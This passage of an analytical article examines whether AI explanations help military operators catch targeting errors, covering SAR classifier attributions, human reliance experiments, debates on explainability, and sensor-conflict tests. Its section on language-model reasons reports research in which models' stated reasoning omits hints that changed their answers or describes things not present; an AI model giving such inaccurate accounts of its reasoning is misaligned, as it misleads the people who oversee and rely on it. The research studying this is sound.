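With three regions, a region's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when no other region is visible, 1/6 when one other is, and 1/3 when both others are. The vehicle raises the score by 2 when the image is otherwise empty, 2 when only the shadow is visible, 3 when only the background is visible, and 3 when both are. Its Shapley value is 2/3 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1 for the shadow and 5.5 for the background, and the three values add up to the full score of 9. The background therefore accounts for 61% of the "launcher" score, which should concern anyone about to approve a strike on the vehicle.

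On real MSTAR images, Li and colleagues found that the background's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so high accuracy did not rule out heavy reliance on the background. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports a share of up to 55.7% for networks in a test with changing scenes.

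The result depends on choices that are not visible in the final number. Someone has to decide that "background" is one of the features. Exact values for *n* features require 2 to the power *n* runs of the model. That is eight runs for three features but far too many if every pixel is a feature, so software has to group pixels or estimate the values. It must also fill any region it hides. Li and colleagues used random noise because a region set to zero would look like a radar shadow. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that the method assumes independent features and can give wrong explanations when they are not. A vehicle and its shadow are not independent, and a radar would rarely record one without the other.

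### Similar examples and counterfactuals

Software can also show the training images that the model treats as most similar to the new one. It measures the distance between the network's internal features for the new image and those stored for each training image, then returns the closest images. The analyst in the example would see a row of launchers beside trees and might notice that the trees match better than the vehicles.

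*Cluster Paths* (2025) tests this method on animal pictures with coloured patches added as a false cue. For each picture, the software retrieved the 75 nearest training examples at every layer of the network. When the picture had a red patch, more than 90% of those examples had one too, whatever the animal. The method is weaker when two things always occur together. If every launcher in the training set stands by trees, the nearest images will contain both, and an analyst would probably take them as support for the label.

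A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the model's label. Given the image and an alternative label such as "lorry", the software searches for the smallest edit that makes the model switch to that label, and returns the edited image. If moving the same vehicle onto open ground changes the label from "launcher" to "lorry", even a commander with no technical training can easily see that the background affected the result. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the edited image.

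The smallest edit, however, is often a faint change to scattered pixels that means nothing to a person. Designers therefore restrict the search to realistic changes, but they may not think to include a change of background. An engineer can instead change the backgrounds across a whole test set. Shaya cites an experiment in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% after researchers did this.

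### Readable models and records

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A program might take a few measurements from the image and apply a rule such as "launcher if the vehicle is 11 to 14 metres long and reflects strongly at one end" (an invented rule). It outputs the label with the rule and the measurements, so the explanation matches the computation exactly. The rule does not include trees, but they could still affect the result if the measuring software mistook a fallen trunk for part of the lorry and overestimated its length.

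*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) seeks a compromise between readable rules and neural networks. It splits a network's features into components that correspond to physical radar reflections from parts of the target. Earlier designs fed readable measurements into a network, but the features that decided the label remained opaque. A network's features often mix several reflections, and errors in separating these reflections make the explanation less reliable. Features that separate cleanly may also be worse at telling targets apart.

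Records of data and software provide a more limited explanation. For each recommendation, the system can store the image, the time, the sensor, the viewing angle, the model version and a reference to the training set. If the records show that all the training images of launchers came from one wooded site, an investigator has good reason to suspect, though not proof, that the model relied on the trees to label the object. The investigator can also run the same model on the same image months later and apply any of the other methods, as long as an update has not overwritten the model.

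The viewing angle is particularly worth storing. Shaya found that, with a fixed amount of training data from ATRNet-STAR, average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. When the training set covered the new angle for most vehicles but not for a few, the network usually misclassified those few as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. A heat map does not show such gaps in the training data.

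Assaad and Dorsey suggest "system cards" that set out a system's scope and objectives from the planning stage. They warn that a legal review of a system's original use may not cover a later use, and give Project Maven's shift to targeting as an example.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody has a set of correct heat maps for comparison, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly.

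In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on the model should change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. For the lorry, such a method would draw a neat outline of the vehicle whatever features the classifier had used, and an operator would find it reassuring.

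Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate objects as well as classify them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially built tasks with several objects in each picture. Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it highlights the right things.

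Another test is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important. If blanking the trees lowers the "launcher" score far more than blanking an equally large patch elsewhere, the explanation was probably right. In an experiment that Shaya cites, removing the background cut a trained radar classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and removing the vehicle cut it only slightly further, to 27%. But an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training set, so some of the drop may come from the hole itself. Retraining on blanked images solves that problem, but the test then applies to a different model.

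Planting a known cause gives the clearest answer, because the researcher knows what the model could have used. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a false cue to the training images. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then trained models to produce heat maps that lay on the clothing. This increased the share of heat on the clothing by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy without the false cue rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy more, by an average of up to 4.8 points, although it worked less well against the tint.

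This matters to anyone buying such a system, because a supplier asked to provide sensible heat maps could train the model to produce them without much reducing its reliance on the trees.

### How noise affects explanations

Noise can distort an explanation as well as a label. Gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, and radar speckle is likely to make this worse. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a heat map for each and averages the maps. The averaged map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to the model. An opponent might also distort heat maps on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that did this by attacking the explanation method.

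Networks can also use the brightness of the ground relative to the target as a cue. Li and colleagues found that this ratio differed between MSTAR's vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images. Randomising it within a range of three decibels reduced the background's share of the score, but large networks still used the texture of the ground. *IRASNet* (2024) raised and lowered the ratio by three decibels. The important pixels for an older network were then scattered over the whole image, while those for a network designed to suppress background lay mostly on the target and its shadow. Erasing background pixels was risky because, in unfamiliar scenery, it also removed parts of the vehicle and shadow.

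### Reasons written by language models

Language models can generate written explanations for a recommendation. *SARVLM* (2025) presents a family of models that recognise targets in radar images and write captions for them. Such a model takes an image and an instruction and generates text one probable word at a time, such as "the long chassis and raised tube indicate a launcher". This process does not guarantee that the text describes what produced the target's label. If a separate classifier chose the label, the language model's explanation can only be a guess.

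*FUSAR-KLIP* (2025) guides a language model through a radar image in stages, as a human expert would, starting with the geography of the area. This is sensible, because crews hide launchers in woods and a good analyst takes that into account. But the explanation has to state that the label "launcher" relies partly on the surroundings. Otherwise a commander may count the wood twice, once as part of the label and again as separate intelligence.

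Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's text mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

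The exact percentages deserve little weight, since Young got an overall rate of 69.7% with one way of judging the text and 82.6% with another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit.

These models write a long working text before a short answer, so it also matters which text a person sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared in the working text but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. An operator with seconds to decide would read only the answer. An investigator could also read the working text if the system had saved it.

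Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer and explain questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

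gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86% (invented figures), the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for it. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. A stated reason is therefore useful evidence about a model's behaviour but not safe to rely on for a single target.

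An analyst can easily check some reasons, such as a model's statement that it ruled out "lorry" because no cargo bed is visible. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested this kind of rejection in text by adding the fact that the model had described as missing and asking again. In one group of three small models, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. In about 32% of specific rejections, the "missing" fact was already in the text, which an analyst could discover by reading it.

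*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input, so a faithfulness test should cover many runs. Training has not solved the problem of unfaithful explanations, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the methods for improving faithfulness as limited.

Results with images are more relevant to the lorry. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that models rarely mentioned subtle visual cues that had swayed them, such as an object's position or the thickness of the box drawn around it. This is a problem for a targeting display, which may well draw boxes around candidate targets. But when models had to tell water birds from land birds and the scenery influenced their answers, every model acknowledged relying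 on the scenery in a significant share of cases. A model that mislabelled the lorry might therefore mention the wood, which would give the analyst a chance to catch the error. If the explanation does not mention the wood, the analyst still cannot rule out that the wood influenced the label.

The text may also describe things that are not in the image. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows models describing a swing-like structure that was not in an overhead picture and missing vehicles that were entering a car park. Sometimes the final answer is right even though the reasoning is false, which *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also found in other image tasks. Liu and colleagues trained models to revise their reasoning using an error detector, which raised average benchmark scores by up to 11.64 points. The detector had the correct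 answer during that training, but nobody has it when the image shows a real, unidentified vehicle.

Adding a heat map does not guarantee that the text beside it is accurate. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), models sometimes attended to the right part of an image and still described it wrongly. A system could show a heat map centred on a lorry next to a sentence about a missile tube that does not exist.

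## Whether explanations help people catch the system's errors

Even a faithful explanation is a safeguard only if it changes what the reader does. It should lead people to accept more of the system's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones than they would without it. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will lead them to accept more recommendations of both kinds.

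Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommended targets, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are mistakes. All the figures are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Mistakes rejected | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Mistakes approved | 10 | 14 |

With explanations, the analyst makes more correct decisions overall but also approves four more false targets. If unfamiliar terrain then lowers the system's accuracy to 50% and the analyst's habits stay the same, explanations reduce the share of correct decisions from 65% to 62.5%. A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore make a harmful explanation look good if the system performs well during the trial.

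To separate the two effects, researchers often ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which compares displays that explain intrusion alarms for drones, uses two measures of this kind. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch after receiving correct advice. Relative positive self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice. The second measure matters more for avoiding unintended engagements.

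### The first large studies

The US military paid for much of the early research. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on explainable AI whose user studies involved about 12,700 people. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on online job platforms.

Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how far to rely on these findings.

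The lesson about wrong answers would matter most for a weapon, but a large independent study found nearly the opposite. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

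That choice corrected a flaw in earlier experiments, where the AI was usually much better than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%. The explanations seemed to help, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

Some of the workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, workers who saw only the answer and confidence were 89% accurate, better than both the AI and the unaided workers. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were 88% accurate. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence alone on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. When the AI erred on the beer reviews and logic questions,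 people with explanations did worse than people who saw only its answer and confidence.

The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves. This could also explain DARPA's more hopeful result, since an explanation can expose an error only to a reader who knows enough to notice it. Most analysts would notice a heat map centred on trees, but far fewer could tell whether a highlighted patch of radar speckle looks like part of a launcher.

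The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided. When the AI was unsure, the display also gave reasons for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, although participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert's explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Operators' satisfaction with a display is therefore poor evidence that it makes their decisions more accurate.

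On the review tasks, these workers also learned after every answer whether they had been right, an advantage that analysts seldom have in war.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Another meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025), on high-stakes decisions, measured people's reliance before and after adding text or visual explanations. Both brought slight improvements that were not statistically significant.

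Fluent explanations may make it harder for people to catch a system's errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on a prediction more when a language model's explanation came with it, and much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive style also slowed people down considerably without improving their decisions. The split between right and wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

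Mishra and colleagues' own experiment bears more directly on sensor fusion. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw what each source indicated separately. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct.

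People followed the AI more when they could see that its sources agreed, but seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations raised average accuracy, but accepting more advice can do that when the advice is right three times out of four.

In the field, agreement between a radar and a camera is usually informative, so an operator should give it some weight. But if a decoy fools both sensors, their agreement is no longer informative, and the display looks the same. The lack of reaction when sensors disagree is more worrying, because some failsafes depend on an operator noticing and acting on a conflict. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the sensors' separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

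Another possible remedy is to have people choose an answer before they see the AI's, which encourages them to think for themselves. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did this, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and chose again. But they spent much less time on the explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. If the trees mislead both the analyst and the classifier into seeing a launcher, the analyst has little reason to study the heat map that would reveal the mistake.

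Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people work before they can accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces overreliance but demands more effort. A team planning tomorrow's strikes probably has time for the extra effort, but a crew facing an incoming missile does not.

### Military tasks and time pressure

Few experiments use a military task. In the largest, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured image. Most then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong. They could then change their answer.

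People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the probability of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those moderately familiar and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than very little. However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer.

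For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may be the reason but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, conditions very different from those in an operations room at the end of a night shift.

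Experience with an accurate system can also make operators less attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications may be badly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice. Their average score on an index of reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The sample is small and the setting is medical, but a similar effect in military use would be worrying. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with worse images, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

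Neither military experiment included explanations. The case for showing explanations to soldiers in combat therefore rests largely on studies of civilian tasks, such as judging beer reviews and pricing used cars.

### The argument against a general requirement

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that armed forces should not have to make every AI weapon explainable, because explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system.

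Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radar missile homes in on radio emissions, and a ship's close-in gun reacts mainly to an object's speed and heading. The crew has to predict when the weapon will and won't work, and can learn to do so without knowing why.

Explanations do not help during a mission that nobody supervises. Wood adds that reviewing them beforehand would not solve the problem, because a list of everything the weapon might encounter would be either too long to use or incomplete.

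Supervised weapons are the harder case for Wood, because someone could read the explanation and intervene. But a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a long one takes too long to read. Wood cites a picture of a dog where the heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looked much like the one supporting "transverse flute". An operator who saw only the husky map would have found it convincing.

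Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box". A force might approve a system because it produces explanations, then hand it to operators who barely know it or who trained on a different one. This is plausible, and it would fit the finding that explanations encourage acceptance, but Wood offers no data showing that forces do this.

Researchers disagree about what the main historical example shows. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Wood attributes the disaster to poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, and argues that a more explainable system would not have prevented it. Kahn and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner,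 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they are right, the crew trusted the machine too little, and a clear reason for the identification might conceivably have helped.

### Handlers instead of users

Wood proposes instead that soldiers treat an opaque system as a handler treats a military dog. A handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood's own Labrador has at least six kinds of sniffing that Wood can tell apart but a stranger could not, even with a written guide.

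In the later paper, Wood applies this to the whole life of a system. Future handlers would take part in its training and try to trick or break it, so that they learned its weaknesses first-hand. In the field, they would decide when to use it and be responsible for the result. After a mission, they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

Trying to break the system is the best part of the proposal, because handlers would otherwise seldom see a highly accurate system fail. The analogy with dogs is weaker in other respects, some of which Wood acknowledges. One faulty model can run on many weapons at once, so a single error can spread in a way that a dog's cannot. Bad training data and electronic warfare cause failures unlike those of a frightened animal. Handlers may also become too attached, like the bomb-disposal soldier who reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve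 a robot.

Operators can learn from experience when a system is likely to be wrong, much as a handler learns to read a dog, but a software update can change a model's behaviour overnight and make that experience out of date. Learning this way also requires feedback. A handler gets it by watching what the dog does, whereas an analyst may never learn whether the building on the screen was really a command post.

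Wood concedes that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system well, but might also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. Only experiments comparing real teams with and without explanations can show which effect is larger.

### Accountability, legal review and finding faults

Assaad and Dorsey take the stricter view that designers should build in explainability and auditability from the start, and that models whose reasoning nobody can examine are poorly suited to military decisions. Commanders are responsible for verifying targets and must also weigh the expected harm to civilians.

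Explanations could also help with legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Assaad and Dorsey point out that a machine-learning system may change after the first review, so lawyers may have to repeat it. An explanation method could help them see whether an updated model relies on different evidence, but they would still need test results to determine whether it had become more dangerous.

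They also concede that Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli system that recommends targets, could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. The difficulty is how forces use such systems, particularly how many targets the systems generate and how quickly. A design requirement would not fix that, which is close to Wood's point about the check box.

Both sides value explanations for engineers, and Directive 3000.09's phrase "relevant personnel" could be read to require no more than that. They disagree about whether to allow an opaque system that performs well in tests but whose errors nobody can trace. Wood would allow it if trained handlers can predict its behaviour, while Assaad and Dorsey would not.

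The stricter view of accountability seems more convincing. Holding a handler responsible settles who answers for a strike, but it is hard to justify if nobody could have foreseen the error. It also does not stop the same fault from recurring in every other weapon that runs the model. Wood assumes that forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets, even if that means missing real ones. Outside scrutiny matters more where commanders choose looser settings.

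### Reported review times in Gaza

Early reporting on Lavender suggested that Israeli personnel had only seconds to decide on each target it generated. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. They cite later reporting and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a less reassuring account, based on a report in +972 Magazine. Before October 2023, Israeli forces used their targeting software as an aid, with extensive oversight. The policy then changed, and a source told the magazine, "We didn't go through them one by one". All these accounts rely on journalists' sources, so the actual review times remain uncertain. Both sets of researchers still treat the level of checking as a matter of command policy that a display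 cannot correct.

Simple arithmetic shows why a force might be tempted to shorten reviews. If software proposes 1,000 names, one officer who spends 20 seconds on each will finish in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual list.)

An officer might read 80 words in 20 seconds and have no time for anything else. That is enough to learn how old the evidence is, how many independent sources support it and whether anything counts against it. The officer could reject a case that rests on a single phone record from last year, but would not have time to find out whether the phone still belongs to the same person, because that means searching another database or asking a colleague.

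Reading a language model's fluent explanation would probably be the worst use of the officer's time, since the reasons it gives may not be the real reasons for the recommendation. A short list of failed checks would be safer, provided that any failed check suspended the recommendation until somebody resolved it. The protection would then come mainly from that rule, and much less from the officer reading the explanation.

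### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for finding faults in a model. Turek describes a tool from DARPA's programme that helps people spot poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems alone. Another method from the programme compares the evidence behind a new prediction with the evidence the model used in training. It raised accuracy in classifying aircraft by type from 87.5% to 88.9%, without needing anyone to read an explanation. Engineers can also spend hours testing whether an explanation is right, so a misleading one is more likely to waste their time than to get someone killed.

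Some evidence supports using explanations to teach people how a model behaves. In a DARPA study of collapsed lungs, radiologists saw examples chosen to show why an algorithm had made its decision. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition. This could be useful when handlers train with a new system. On a live target, however, being able to predict the model's output is a poor substitute for knowing whether it is correct.

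There is a strong case in principle for giving explanations to investigators and legal reviewers, because they have time to check them. But the user studies measured quick individual decisions, so it is still an assumption that explanations help investigators find the true cause of a bad strike more often.

For planners with hours to spare, the value of an explanation depends largely on whether they can check it. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on being able to verify a claim independently than on having an explanation. For example, a note that "the vehicle arrived after 06:00" is useful if the planner can open the earlier image. For operators with only seconds, there is little evidence that explanations prevent errors, and a calibrated confidence score may work just as well.

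A better experiment would give trained crews a realistic targeting system and a time limit, then randomly assign them to see confidence scores with or without explanations. If crews reject half of the wrong recommendations without explanations, researchers would need nearly 400 wrong recommendations in each group to reliably detect a rise to 60%. With a system that errs 5% of the time, that means about 8,000 recommendations per group. Planting extra errors would shorten the experiment but make crews more suspicious of the system than they would be in service.

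## How a system detects that its sensors disagree

Mishra and colleagues found that people may not react when they see a system's sources disagree, so it is safer to have software compare the sensors and raise an alarm. The software needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a conflict, because two working sensors rarely give exactly the same reading.

A sensor conflict is a difference between readings that is larger than the sensors' stated errors can explain, so software needs to know those errors to recognise one. Suppose a camera and a radar report positions 90 metres apart for the same launcher. That gap is routine if each sensor is often 100 metres out, but if each is normally accurate to within a metre, at least one has almost certainly failed.

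### The chi-square test

The usual test scales the squared difference by its expected size:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

ν (nu) is the column of differences between the two readings. For a position on a map, it has two entries, one for east–west and one for north–south. The raised T turns the column into a row, so the result is a single number. S is the covariance matrix of the differences, which describes how large each one usually is and whether they tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by S. If the two sensors' errors are independent, S is the sum of the two sensors' error covariance matrices.

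Tracking software uses the same formula to compare a new reading with a prediction, as Or (2025) explains in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*. S then combines the prediction's uncertainty with the sensor's error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the software uses the correct error sizes, d² follows a chi-square distribution. A designer can look up the threshold that d² would exceed only 5% or 1% of the time from harmless errors. For two-dimensional positions, these thresholds are 5.99 and 9.21.

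In an invented example, the camera's typical error (its standard deviation) is 20 metres on each axis and the radar's is 30. The 90-metre gap lies entirely along the east–west axis. The expected squared difference on that axis is 20² + 30² = 1,300, so d² is 90² / 1,300 = 6.23. This value counts as a conflict at the 95% threshold but not at the 99% one. Harmless errors would produce a value at least this high about 4.4% of the time.

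Interference then raises the radar's typical error to 60 metres. The expected squared difference becomes 20² + 60² = 4,000, so d² falls to 2.03. The alarm stops, although the two positions are still 90 metres apart.

| Radar's typical error | d² for a 90-metre gap | Smallest gap that triggers the 95% alarm | Smallest gap that triggers the 99% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6.23 | 88 m | 109 m |
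| 60 m | 2.03 | 155 m | 192 m |

The software has not malfunctioned. The radar is less accurate and its stated error correctly reflects that, but the larger error can hide a conflict between the sensors. The absence of an alarm means only that any conflict is too small for the test to detect. A careful designer would therefore also monitor the smallest gap the test can detect, and treat a large increase in it as a failed check in its own right.

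### When the stated errors are wrong

Sensor errors change with weather, distance and wear, so some software adjusts its stated errors as it runs. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel*, a 2025 paper on locating radio devices, describes a typical method that discards readings above the 99% threshold and rescales the stated errors by a factor of between 0.5 and 2 when the average d² drifts from its expected value. Rescaling keeps the test realistic as conditions change, but the software may also treat a persistent conflict as ordinary noise. Doubling S in the example would cut d² from 6.23 to 3.12.

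The opposite bias, which Or describes, arises when software discards outliers and then estimates the sensors' errors from the remaining readings. The sensors then appear more accurate than they are. With two-dimensional readings and a 95% threshold, Or's formula gives an average d² of about 1.69 for the accepted readings, instead of the true average of 2. Software that does not correct for this lowers its error estimates, which makes the test stricter, so it discards more valid readings. If it repeated the adjustment until the estimates stopped changing, it would reject about 12% of valid readings instead of 5%.

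The bell curve is also an approximation. Real errors often include more large values than it predicts, and these cause extra false alarms. *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* models the errors of a laser scanner combined with motion sensors as a blend of several bell curves, then transforms the differences so that a chi-square test is approximately valid again. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) drops the bell-curve assumption for satellite navigation, and its detector found real faults in satellite clocks. It mainly suits single faults, which is a serious limit if an enemy interferes with several signals at once.

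### Repeated checks and false alarms

A threshold that looks strict for one check can be far too loose for a system that checks continuously. If software compares two sensors ten times a second, the 95% threshold gives a false alarm every two seconds on average, and the 99% threshold gives one every ten seconds. Reducing this to one an hour would require raising the threshold to about 21. In the example with the 30-metre radar error, the sensors would then have to be 165 metres apart to trigger an alarm. The satellite-navigation detector described above uses a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of simultaneous tests. This also makes each test less sensitive.

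Another remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms at the 95% threshold would occur only once in 8,000 sets of three checks. But the errors are seldom independent, because a radar that reads too far east now will probably still do so a tenth of a second later.

Averaging can reveal a smaller conflict that persists. A steady gap of 45 metres gives a d² of only 1.56 in a single check, but averaging nine independent readings from each sensor raises it to 14, well above the 99% threshold. A slightly bent camera mount would also produce a steady gap, so the alarm would indicate a lasting difference but not necessarily that anything dangerous had happened.

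Satellite navigation provides some practical evidence. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes methods that compare a phone's satellite receiver with its motion sensors, which spoofed signals do not affect. One such method sets its threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate, but its designers conceded that keeping the rate low was difficult. Another study achieved a low rate but never tested its method against spoofed signals. That result shows little about the method's value, because a detector that never raised an alarm would also produce no false alarms.

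Field tests show that a detector can notice interference and still misidentify it. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes tests of inexpensive receivers at Jammertest, a trial with real interference. Most errors on the jamming day were brief and came from slow responses when jamming started or stopped. But under two types of jamming, one receiver's accuracy fell to 50% because it wrongly reported spoofing. The mistake could matter because a failsafe might need to ignore a spoofed position but could wait for a jammed signal to return.

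### Why working sensors disagree

Sensors often disagree for harmless reasons, and the chi-square test does not account for all of them. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors separately on the same driving scenes, one using camera images and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Of 187,544 real objects, both detectors found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. A system that raised an alarm whenever only one detector found an object would have done so for 31% of the objects.

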